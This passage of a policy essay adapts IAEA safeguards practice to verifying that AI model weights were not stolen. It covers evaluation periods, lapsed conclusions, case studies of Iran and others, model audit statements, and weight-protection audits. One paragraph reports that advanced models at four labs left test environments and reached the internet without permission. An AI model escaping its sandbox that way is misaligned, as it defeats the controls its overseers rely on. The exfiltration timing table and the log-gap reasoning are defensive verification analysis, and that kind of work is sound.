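
In the last column, most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first two years. After 52 months, waiting longer barely helps, and the verifier can get below 15% only by searching for the kinds of theft that would otherwise stay hidden. The 40% is only an illustration because nobody knows what share of thefts never surface, but the real share is surely not zero.

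Waiting is more useful if the verifier rechecks old evidence as methods improve. The IAEA was unsure what to make of its two particles in 1997, but it had a much firmer case six years later, when more samples agreed. With computers, the chance to recheck often comes when someone publishes the signs of a particular intruder. After Google described BRICKSTORM, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told The Stack he expected many organisations that actively searched for the hackers to find that the hackers had been in their systems for some time. A verifier with stored copies of a lab's logs and network appliances could run such a search within days, including on machines the lab had since replaced.

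An evaluation period of about 18 months seems a defensible minimum if the thieves resemble the spies in Mandiant's cases, and a little over three years if they resemble the BRICKSTORM group. Governments worry most about attackers like the BRICKSTORM group, so the longer period is the better default for the most capable models.

### Whether a late conclusion is still useful

AI models age much faster than nuclear material. According to a 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, the median time a model spends at the top of its capability index is about seven weeks. If the average is also close to seven weeks, about ten newer models will have held first place after 17 months, and about thirty after 52 months. A statement about models from four years ago is of little use to a government that has to decide now whether to trust an agreement.

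The verifier should keep evaluating a model for as long as a stolen copy would give its holder something that is not freely available. A model's rank is a poor guide to this, because a model remains just as capable after others overtake it. If it could find flaws in power station software when the lab trained it, a stolen copy can still do so four years later, at least where operators have not repaired them. The theft matters much less once anyone can download an equally capable model.

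A late conclusion also provides some evidence about the lab's security. If the verifier finds no theft from the 2027 models after three years of checks, the lab's security was probably decent in 2027 and perhaps still is in 2030. The inference about 2030 is weak if the lab has since moved to new data centres and replaced half its staff. A long evaluation also gives managers a reason to be honest about a theft, because the verifier will keep the records and search them again for years, with better methods each time.

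The waiting period applies only to the conclusion that no theft took place. If the verifier discovers a theft in the second month, the affected governments need to know at once, so that they can assume someone else has the model and the lab can close the security gap.

The IAEA issues the narrower conclusion every year while it evaluates a state for the broader one, so governments have some answer in the meantime. A verifier could do the same on a rolling schedule. With a wait of 39 months, it could publish both a narrow conclusion about the declared copies for 2029 and its full conclusion for 2026 in mid-2030. Governments would get a recent conclusion and a well-tested one every year, though the two would never cover the same models. The schedule also determines how long the lab has to keep its records. If the verifier is to recheck the logs from January 2026 before it concludes in mid-2030,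 the lab has to keep them for about four and a half years, eighteen times the usual 90 days.

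## Step 5: withhold or withdraw the conclusion when the evidence fails

The IAEA draws the broader conclusion separately for each year. A state that received it for 2024 doesn't automatically receive it for 2025, because staff have to make the same three findings again from the new year's evidence. If they can't, the conclusion lapses. Last year's conclusion still stands, and the IAEA isn't accusing the state of anything. In a retraction, the IAEA would be saying that an earlier conclusion was wrong.

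The published totals don't show how often states lose the broader conclusion, because a state that loses it can offset one that gains it. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) gives a total of 74 states with the conclusion for 2022, and the total was 75 for both 2024 and 2025.

A lapse in the conclusion should change how inspectors work, because the conclusion lets them visit less sensitive sites less often. Goodman, Budlong Sylvester and colleagues (2016) argue in *Adjusting Safeguards Implementation when the IAEA is Unable to Reaffirm a Previously Drawn Safeguards Conclusion* that the IAEA should then redo its analysis of routes to a bomb, taking account of whatever prevented it from reaffirming the conclusion, and make the specific changes the new analysis calls for. For example, if the IAEA can no longer rule out a secret reprocessing plant, used reactor fuel becomes a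 plausible source of plutonium again. Inspectors should then check the fuel more often, but they may not need to change anything at a store of natural uranium. Similarly, if a lab loses the logs from one backup site, the verifier should search that site and its connections before rereading the logs from everywhere else.

### Ukraine and the outdated protocols

Ukraine has both agreements in force and cooperates with inspectors. The IAEA found nothing there that would raise a proliferation concern, but it drew only the narrower conclusion for 2025. According to the European Union, it was "again not able to draw the broader conclusion" because it could not verify some of the material Ukraine had declared.

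Ukraine kept the conclusion about its declared material but lost the one about all its nuclear material, which is a little puzzling because the obstacle concerns declared material. The European Union credits the inspectors' work in the country but doesn't explain further. The IAEA probably had enough other evidence about the declared material, such as records, but could not draw a conclusion about all material in a country where inspectors can't follow up every question.

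A lab could end up in Ukraine's position if it kept a copy of its weights in a data centre abroad and the government there denied the verifier access. The verifier should withhold its full conclusion even though the lab did nothing wrong, and say who is responsible for the lack of access. If the verifier made an exception for blameless labs, a dishonest lab could exploit it by keeping a copy somewhere the verifier was sure to be refused.

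The IAEA changed its own standard for states with the 1974 small quantities protocol. These states received a conclusion for 2023 but not for 2024, although nothing had happened in them and their legal position was the same. The IAEA cites the limits that the old text puts on verification and the long time that has passed since the Board offered a better text in 2005.

The number of affected states fell by four for 2025. In the twelve months to June 2025, five states amended their old protocols and Saudi Arabia rescinded its protocol. Losing the conclusion may have prompted some of them, though the IAEA had been urging states to amend or rescind these protocols for almost twenty years, and several may have been about to act anyway. An agreement on AI may well exempt small labs from inspection to save money. The verifier should then issue no conclusion about those labs, and the exemption should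 have an end date so that ending it doesn't depend on persuading them to give it up.

### Libya's missing drums

In March 2023 the IAEA told its member states that ten drums holding about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium concentrate had gone missing from a Libyan site outside the government's control. Reuters' *IAEA confirms almost all missing uranium in Libya now accounted for* reports that the agency later told them most of it had been found at the same site. The concentrate is milled ore that must be converted and enriched before anyone can make a bomb from it, and 2.5 tonnes is at most a quarter of a significant quantity.

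The first announcement was accurate, because the drums were not where inspectors expected them, but it would have been a mistake to add that somebody had stolen them. If a lab can't find three disks that held its weights, the verifier should likewise tell the parties promptly that the disks are missing and keep looking. Finding the disks would be less conclusive than finding drums that still held their uranium, because someone could have copied a disk and put it back.

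### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA lost access to Iran's nuclear programme in stages. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. From then on the IAEA could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material, though it could still check the declared plants, which inspectors visited almost daily.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over its earlier undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation. Inspectors returned to many undamaged plants that autumn, according to the Director General's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). But on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution, Iran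 cancelled its agreement with the Agency on resuming inspections.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped. According to the IAEA's 4 June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had since returned to only one of Iran's declared sites, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They visited Bushehr again in September, but by mid-November they still had no access to any other plant.

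The Agency has therefore lost what it calls continuity of knowledge. Inspectors measure a container once, seal it, put it under a camera, and rely on that measurement on later visits for as long as the seal and the recordings are unbroken. After a break, the measurement shows only how much material was there before the break.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. If all of that was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, and the IAEA estimated the other 8 kg from operating records. By November 2026 the IAEA had gone 17 months without checking this stock, against its detection goal of one month.

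Satellite images have filled very little of the gap. In early 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but not what the vehicles carried. When the Agency asked to inspect the tunnels, Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, but the IAEA has never inspected it and in June 2026 didn't know exactly where it was. By November the Agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

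The June report lists many things the IAEA can't verify, including the size and location of the uranium stock, the number of centrifuges, and whether Iran has suspended enrichment. In a further report, of 13 November 2026, the IAEA's overall finding was that it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

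The double negative is deliberate, because the IAEA isn't saying that Iran diverted anything. Before the 2025 attacks, it had reported "no indication" of a systematic programme to build a weapon, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile verification*. For 2025, it withheld its conclusion only for the declared material it could not verify, according to a joint statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States (the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

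A verifier that loses access to one of a lab's five data centres could do the same and withhold its statement for that centre alone. This works for the narrower claim that the declared copies at a given centre remained under the lab's control, but not for the full claim that nobody copied the weights, because one copy taken from the fifth centre would make the full claim false however well the verifier had searched the other four.

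### When sanctions depend on the conclusion

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and the Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231. The resolution gave legal effect to two different IAEA statements.

The earlier sanctions resolutions ended when the Security Council received a report that Iran had taken the first steps the deal required, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). That report dealt only with those steps, so it was not the broader conclusion. An annex to the resolution kept some restrictions in force for fixed terms, which the broader conclusion could end early. For example, the restriction on ballistic missile work was to last eight years from the deal's adoption in October 2015, or until the IAEA reported the broader conclusion, if that came sooner.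 The whole resolution was to expire after ten years.

Drawing the conclusion could therefore bring relief forward, but withholding it could not stop relief from coming. The IAEA never drew it for Iran, but the eight years still ran out in October 2023. France, Germany and the United Kingdom then had the old resolutions reimposed on 28 September 2025, about three weeks before the ten years were up. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that they cited Iran's violations of the deal, so the broader conclusion played no part in that either.

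The fixed dates protected the Agency from lobbying by governments. If the restrictions could have ended only with the broader conclusion, their end would have depended on a technical judgement by IAEA staff, and every government with a stake in the outcome would have had a reason to try to influence that judgement. But the dates also gave Iran less reason to earn the conclusion, since it could wait for the restrictions to expire.

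An agreement on AI might similarly offer labs lighter inspections or easier access to chips once they have a favourable statement. But if a lab automatically loses its licence when the conclusion lapses, an engineer who notices that the logs failed over a weekend has a strong reason to say nothing. It would be better to reserve automatic penalties for refusing access or concealing a failure. A lapse on its own could lead to more inspections instead.

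### Who decides, and under what pressure

The IAEA's staff decide whether they can draw a conclusion, but the Board, which consists of governments, decides whether a state is in non-compliance and whether to report it to the Security Council. The Board has wide discretion in this. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that governments have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, presumably to leave themselves room for unusual cases. The Agency's glossary defines it as a violation of the safeguards agreement, but the glossary has no legal status.

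On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). It was the first referral of Iran in twenty years. The Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any measure.

Those two countries and Iran said in a joint statement that the decision had no legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access to the bombed plants "materially impossible". By November Iran was also arguing that it had no duty to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack.

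Iran has some reason to distrust the process. Military action followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026, and the United States both took part in the attacks and backed the resolution to refer Iran. The US State Department has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy.

The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, replied by letter to the complaint about the reward, promising efforts to protect confidential information. He has also condemned attacks on nuclear plants anywhere. The Agency concedes that the strikes created an "unprecedented situation" but maintains that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. In the November report, Grossi proposed "incremental steps" by which inspectors could return, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

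Iran's argument about safety is weak for the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks left undamaged, since Iran let inspectors into many of them that autumn. The argument is more plausible for collapsed tunnels. But whoever is to blame, inspectors have not seen the uranium, so the IAEA cannot conclude that it is all there.

For this reason, a verifier of AI labs should separate the two decisions, as the IAEA does. Its technical staff should decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion and publish the result before the governments meet to discuss consequences. They should also keep the details of a lapse confidential temporarily, because announcing, for example, that a particular data centre has had no working logs since March would help a thief.

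### Whether a broader conclusion has ever been false

The nearest thing to a public test of the broader conclusion is Baker's 2023 survey. Baker knew of no secret plant for making nuclear material in any state with an Additional Protocol in force, a group that includes every state with the broader conclusion. This finding covers only plants, so it leaves open whether a state with the conclusion has ever held smaller amounts of undeclared material, such as a few grams left over from old experiments. South Korea's undeclared work came to light about three years before its first broader conclusion, so it isn't a case of a false conclusion.

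The lack of a known false conclusion is only moderately reassuring, because a state gets fewer routine inspections once it has the conclusion, which leaves fewer chances to discover an error. If each false conclusion had a 20% chance of being discovered and the IAEA had been wrong about five states, there would be a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of the errors had been found.

A verifier also needs a rule for correcting its past statements. If a lab learns in 2031 that an intruder copied its model in March 2027, the statement for 2027 is wrong, but those for 2028 to 2030 may still be literally true, since each covers only its own year. But readers of the later statements will have assumed that the model had not been stolen. The verifier should retract the 2027 statement and add a notice to each later one that covers the same model.

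### What inspectors can repair and a lab cannot

If Iran let the inspectors back in, they could largely restore their knowledge of its uranium by measuring it again. Suppose they found all 440.9 kg, still at 60%. Iran could have diverted some of the original stock only if it had secretly made more uranium at 60% to replace it. This is one reason the uninspected plant at Isfahan and the uncounted centrifuges matter so much. If inspectors could rule out secret enrichment, a full stock would show that Iran had diverted none of it, and they would not need to know what happened on each day without inspections.

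Inspectors may still be unable to account for all the uranium, because some may lie under rubble or have leaked from broken containers. If they found only 400 kg, they would have to decide whether the bombing explained the shortfall. Even if they measured perfectly, they would be comparing the result with a starting figure that includes 8 kg nobody verified.

A lab can't repair a gap in its logs by counting its weights again, because all the files will be there whether or not someone copied them. If the logs for three days in March are gone and nobody else kept a record, no later search can recreate them. The verifier can at best show that a theft over the network was physically impossible during the gap. For a model that takes up a terabyte, RAND's cautious assumption is that a thief needs at least 100 gigabytes. The time it takes to send that much depends on the speed of the connection:

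| Speed of the outside connection | Shortest gap in which 100 GB could leave |
| --- | --- |
| 10 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 13 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 80 seconds |

A lab with a 10-megabit connection could lose its traffic logs for an afternoon and keep its conclusion, as long as the verifier had reliable records of every other route by which the weights could leave. On a 10-gigabit connection, even the gap in the logs while the logging server restarts could be enough for the lab to lose its conclusion. Gaps also add up. Five gaps of five hours on the 10-megabit connection total 25 hours, long enough for a thief to send the 100 gigabytes in parts.

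The best remedy for a logging failure is the network provider's own count of outgoing data. Providers eventually delete these counts, so the lab should have to report the failure within a day or so. Iran's safeguards agreement similarly requires it to report "without delay" on the plants damaged in the attacks, but Iran has not done so.

A confirmed theft cannot be remedied, because even a verifier who watched police wipe the thief's computer could not rule out other copies. A government that kept its promise to delete a stolen model could not prove that it had done so.

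The lab can receive a full conclusion again only for a different model, one that it has protected and kept complete records on since the first checkpoint. It should train that model from scratch. If it only adjusted the old model, a thief who has the old weights might need to steal only a small file of changes to get the new version.

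## Step 6: word a statement about an AI lab that the evidence supports

A verifier could try to sign any of four statements about a model's weights, each of which claims more than the one before:

1. The register statement: "On 31 December, every copy in the lab's register was in its recorded place."
2. The protections statement: "The protections listed below worked throughout the year."
3. The search statement: "We searched the systems listed below and found no indication that anyone made an unauthorised copy."
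4. The absence statement: "Nobody made an unauthorised copy."

Governments want the absence statement, and it is the only one that no verifier could honestly sign today.

### What each statement needs

To check the register statement, the verifier visits each recorded place, computes the file's fingerprint and compares it with the register. A missing copy or a wrong fingerprint makes the statement false, but an unrecorded copy does not, because the statement covers only the entries in the register. A verifier could sign this statement today at any lab that keeps its weights in a few central places. It is almost no evidence about theft, since copying a file leaves the recorded copies in place and unchanged.

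The protections statement is harder because it includes the word "throughout", so a single lapse, such as a former employee's account staying open for a week, makes it false. Occasional inspections can easily miss a lapse. If a protection was off for 10 days of the year and the verifier checks it on 12 random days, the chance of noticing is 29%. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to check on 94 days. The verifier therefore needs automatic records that run all year and that the lab can't alter.

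Few large labs would pass without exceptions. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian summary of an essay in the American magazine of that name, mentions recent reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their advanced models had left test environments and reached the internet without permission. A certificate that those environments had stayed isolated all year would have been wrong at all four companies. A lab may protect its stored weights better than its test environments, but a model under test runs from a copy of those weights. A verifier could certify particular protections today and list the lapses it found.

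To make the search statement, the verifier needs the access and records described under Step 2, and enough time for thefts to surface. The statement is false if the verifier didn't search as described, or if it overlooked or omitted an indication it had. A theft that the search missed doesn't make the statement false, which is why a verifier can sign it today and why readers should be careful with it. If a lab deletes its logs after 90 days, the statement might honestly cover only the last three months.

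One unauthorised copy anywhere makes the absence statement false. To sign it, the verifier would need a search that covers every route, including the employee with legitimate access. It could settle for less than certainty. Baker and colleagues, writing about rules on large-scale computing, mention that a verifier might consider 90% credence enough. For weight theft, the search needed to reach 90% depends on the probability of theft beforehand:

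| Probability of theft before the search | Detection probability needed for 90% confidence that no theft occurred |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | None, because confidence is already 95% |
| 30% | 74% |
| 60% | 93% |

A 90% rule therefore doesn't help two governments that start with different estimates of the probability of theft. An agreement could instead set a minimum probability of detecting theft by each route.

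Better chips might eventually support a different claim. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features built into AI chips could let a verifier confirm that a model's weights stay encrypted and that only other chips with the same features can decrypt them. The verifier could then state that no copy can run outside approved chips, even if someone has taken the encrypted file. This restriction would remove most of the harm of a theft. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could hack existing versions of these features, so no verifier should sign such a statement yet.

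### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance work other than audits of financial accounts, sets two levels of assurance and words the conclusion differently for each. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low, and states the conclusion positively, for example that a company's report is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the report is materially wrong.

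Suppose a company reports that it has 10,000 tonnes of grain in storage. To give reasonable assurance, an auditor might measure the grain in a sample of silos and check the delivery notes. For limited assurance, the auditor might only question the managers and check whether the figure is plausible given last year's harvest.

A verifier can give reasonable assurance on the register statement, because it can check every entry. It can do the same for the protections statement where automatic records exist, but for a rule such as "staff don't share passwords", it can probably offer only limited assurance. The search statement essentially amounts to limited assurance of the absence claim, since the verifier reports that nothing it found suggests a theft.

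However, an auditor who gives limited assurance about the grain could measure the silos next month and give reasonable assurance, whereas a verifier who has searched a lab for three years may still be unable to rule out theft by an insider. The verifier's wording is negative because better evidence doesn't exist, so "limited" doesn't imply a quick or cheap search. But an auditor who never looked could also truthfully say that nothing had come to their attention, so the search statement has to list what the verifier did. Accountants do something similar in a third kind of engagement, called agreed-upon procedures, where they report what they checked and found and leave the conclusion to the reader.

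### A model statement

Here is how a search statement might read, with invented names and numbers:

> Statement on the weights of Model M for 2026, issued on 30 June 2030
>
> 1. We searched the systems listed in Annex A and found no indication that anyone made an unauthorised copy of the weights of Model M between 1 January and 31 December 2026. We do not conclude that nobody made one.
>
> 2. "Weights" means every version of Model M above the agreed level of capability. It includes compressed versions, and pieces that together, over the life of the model, exceed a tenth of its size. A copy is unauthorised if the agreement does not permit it, whoever made or approved it. An "indication" is evidence that, in our judgement, points to such a copy.
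>
> 3. We checked the register of copies, compared the lab's traffic records with its network providers' counts, examined 1,200 machines, of which we chose 400 ourselves, and interviewed 60 current and former employees. We searched the stored records again 39 months after the period ended.
>
> 4. The lab has no traffic logs for its second data centre from 3 to 5 March 2026. The network provider counted 40 gigabytes leaving the site in those days, which is less than a tenth of the model's size. Our methods would probably miss a copy made by an employee with permission to read the whole file.
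>
> 5. We did not examine the servers of Partner P, which refused us access. This statement does not cover models that others trained on Model M's answers, the lab's research methods, or copies that anyone made before or after 2026.
>
> 6. We will withdraw this statement if we learn of an unauthorised copy made in 2026, or learn that someone altered or withheld records we relied on. We will then inform all parties within two days and add a notice to our later statements on Model M. We may suspend this statement at any time without giving a reason.

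The warning in clause 1 comes directly after the finding because people who quote the statement will probably quote only its first lines. Partner P's refusal is serious. If the partner held a full copy of the weights, the verifier should withhold the statement until it gets access, as it would for a data centre it could not enter. If the partner could only query the model, listing the refusal is enough.

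Clause 6 requires the verifier to withdraw the statement after a theft comes to light, even if the statement is still literally true. Without that rule, the verifier could defend the statement by pointing out that it had claimed only to have found nothing. The verifier may also suspend the statement without giving a reason, so that it can investigate a new lead without announcing it.

Annex A should be confidential, because a list of the systems the verifier searched would also show a thief which ones it had not searched. Governments would see the annex, while the public would have to rely on the summary in clause 3.

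### What proposals for AI agreements would verify

Researchers have borrowed from the IAEA in designing checks on AI, mostly to find out who is training or running large models. Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework so that its conclusion followed logically from its parts. Companies would declare the large groups of AI chips they own and how they use them. The verifier would check four things: whether companies really used the chips as declared, whether those uses obeyed the rules, whether the declared chips also did undeclared work, and whether anyone had undeclared chips. Confirming all four would establish that the declarations were correct and complete and that nobody had broken the rules on a large scale.

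This works better for computing than for weights. "Large-scale" here means thousands of chips running for months, which takes conspicuous buildings and a lot of electricity. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips partly because stored data takes up much less space. Stolen weights are stored data, and copying them takes hardly any computing. The scheme could still help after a theft, because inspectors might notice the undeclared work if a thief in a participating country ran the stolen model on thousands of chips. A smaller operation could fall within the margin of error of some of the measurements.

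*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten methods for finding unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. Governments could use five of them, including satellite images and customs records, without the other side's permission. Three require inspections, and two require special features in chips. The survey cites IAEA precedents for several methods, including satellite images and seals. It also lists ways to evade each method, such as hiding hardware from data centre inspectors and doctoring the logs.

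Neither proposal aims to verify that no model has been stolen. Baker and colleagues don't necessarily cover labs' general cybersecurity, though they think chip features and network monitoring devices could help check some security rules, and that whistleblowers could reveal whether most employees follow the rules that affect their daily work. Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors confirm that data centres follow required security protocols, and ask staff at AI companies about security concerns. Both proposals could supply evidence for a protections statement, but to support the search statement, a verifier would have to add its own searches for intruders, copies and outgoing data.

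### Cautions from arms control

The declarations that Baker and colleagues propose would include the weights themselves, so a careless version of the scheme would give thieves another place to steal them. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sees a general problem in this and introduces it with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and Washington wanted seven. Daley writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of a technical calculation. Inspections would also have given the other side a chance to spy, and the treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

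Daley argues that every increase in assurance about AI may expose something valuable, and that solving one problem can worsen another. Better software for analysing records would help inspectors detect violations, but it would also help them infer secrets that the records were not meant to reveal. His example is an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, but the argument applies at least as strongly to weights. An inspector who learns that a backup site has poor cameras could use that knowledge to help steal the weights stored there.

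One reply is to give inspectors' equipment broad access but limit what it reports. Baker and colleagues describe computers whose security both sides can confirm, which would process a lab's records and release only a short result, such as "pass". Companies are developing tools on this principle. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), Lucid Computing is building software that runs in a protected area of a chip and gives only yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether a particular model is running there. Free Times adds that such tools can't detect training in hidden data centres and depend on the goodwill of the party being inspected.

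This reply works for routine checks, because neither the number of gigabytes that left a building nor a file's fingerprint reveals much about how a model works. It works less well when a check fails. The verifier then has to find out whether an employee stole the weights or a technician mislabelled a backup, which takes people who can read logs and ask questions. Daley is therefore right that the conflict remains, but an agreement can limit it to the cases that need investigation. The agreement can also let the lab's government approve the investigators and have them work on the lab's premises.

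Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warn that writers on AI often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA works inside a state to establish that its civilian nuclear programme is civilian. In arms control, states agree on limits and verify that the other side keeps to them, using methods that range from very intrusive inspections to entirely remote monitoring.

For weights, the distinction matters most in deciding who signs the statement. An American regulator might accept a search statement from an American audit firm. The Chinese government would have little reason to accept it, because the firm depends on American clients and courts. It would want its own inspectors, or a joint body, and the same rights in American labs that it granted in Chinese ones. The IAEA is an imperfect model for this because the five nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States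 and China, accept its inspections only at selected civilian sites.

Domestic and international audits would need much of the same evidence, so labs could begin keeping traffic records and lists of copies of the weights for a domestic audit and use them later in an international one. Panda and McKeon expect the main obstacles to be political, as they were with nuclear weapons. A better search wouldn't remove those obstacles, but it would at least give negotiators a procedure that someone had already tried.

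### What a clean statement tells a thief and a careless reader

A clean statement might also help a thief. Suppose the search detects half of all thefts, and the thief knows this. Until the verifier reports, the thief has to assume a 50% chance that the theft has been detected. If the verifier then publishes a clean statement for that year, the thief can be almost sure that it hasn't been, and may feel safe leaving a hidden program in place and returning for the next model.

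The long wait before the conclusion reduces this harm, because a thief who took weights in 2026 would not be reassured until 2030. A verifier investigating a theft must not issue a clean statement to mislead the thief, since nobody could trust its statements afterwards. It can issue nothing, but the thief could then take its silence as a warning and destroy evidence.

The IAEA's practice suggests a partial solution. It still had 63 states under evaluation for 2025, so a state learns little from being one of them. If 40% of labs without a detected theft were also waiting for a statement at any time, a thief who saw no statement would put the chance that the theft had been detected at 71% instead of 100%. A cautious thief would probably still cover his tracks, so the verifier should copy the records it needs before anyone could notice a delay.

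False comfort seems to me to be the wrong name for the second danger only in that it sounds mild.

A government that reads "no indication" as "no theft" may relax its own defences, or go on restraining its companies while a third party runs the stolen model. Newspapers have already reported the IAEA's careful wording as certainty, and a lab's marketing department would have more reason to do so. Even a good verifier will eventually be wrong. If it issues yearly statements for six labs over ten years, and each statement has an independent 4% chance of covering an unnoticed theft, the chance that at least one does is 91%.

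This is a decisive argument against signing the absence statement. It is a weaker argument against the search statement, because without that statement governments would have to rely on the lab's own assurances, which contain even less information about how anyone checked. The verifier can reduce the danger by forbidding labs to quote the finding without its warning, and by refusing to issue a badge or grade that labs could use in advertisements.

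### What current audits and talks cover

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee.

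The outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That corresponds to the protections statement, but these controls concern the models' capabilities and behavior, in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats, and whether the models break into other systems. The quoted passages don't mention theft of the weights, so an auditor could report that everything operates as intended without having examined how the lab guards them.

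A company may add those protections to the audit. Even then, readers would find it hard to compare two companies' results because, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. The signatories plan to meet to agree on standards, and could include a register of weight copies and a minimum period for keeping logs.

State measures such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor registry raise the same question of what the auditor certifies. A registry can determine who may act as an auditor, but registering an auditor involves no finding about any lab. An audit of whether a company follows its own safety plan can support, at most, a statement about how the weights are protected, and only if the plan covers them.

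There is even less to certify between governments so far. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

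Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. A verifier can't check compliance with an unwritten understanding. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports Xi's more general call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions lab inspections or rules on protecting weights.

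Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which China opposed. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The incident channel is the part of the dialogue most relevant to weight theft, because either government could use it to warn the other that someone has stolen a model. For that to work, the two sides would have to agree that a theft counts as an incident and that a government should report a suspected theft before it is sure.
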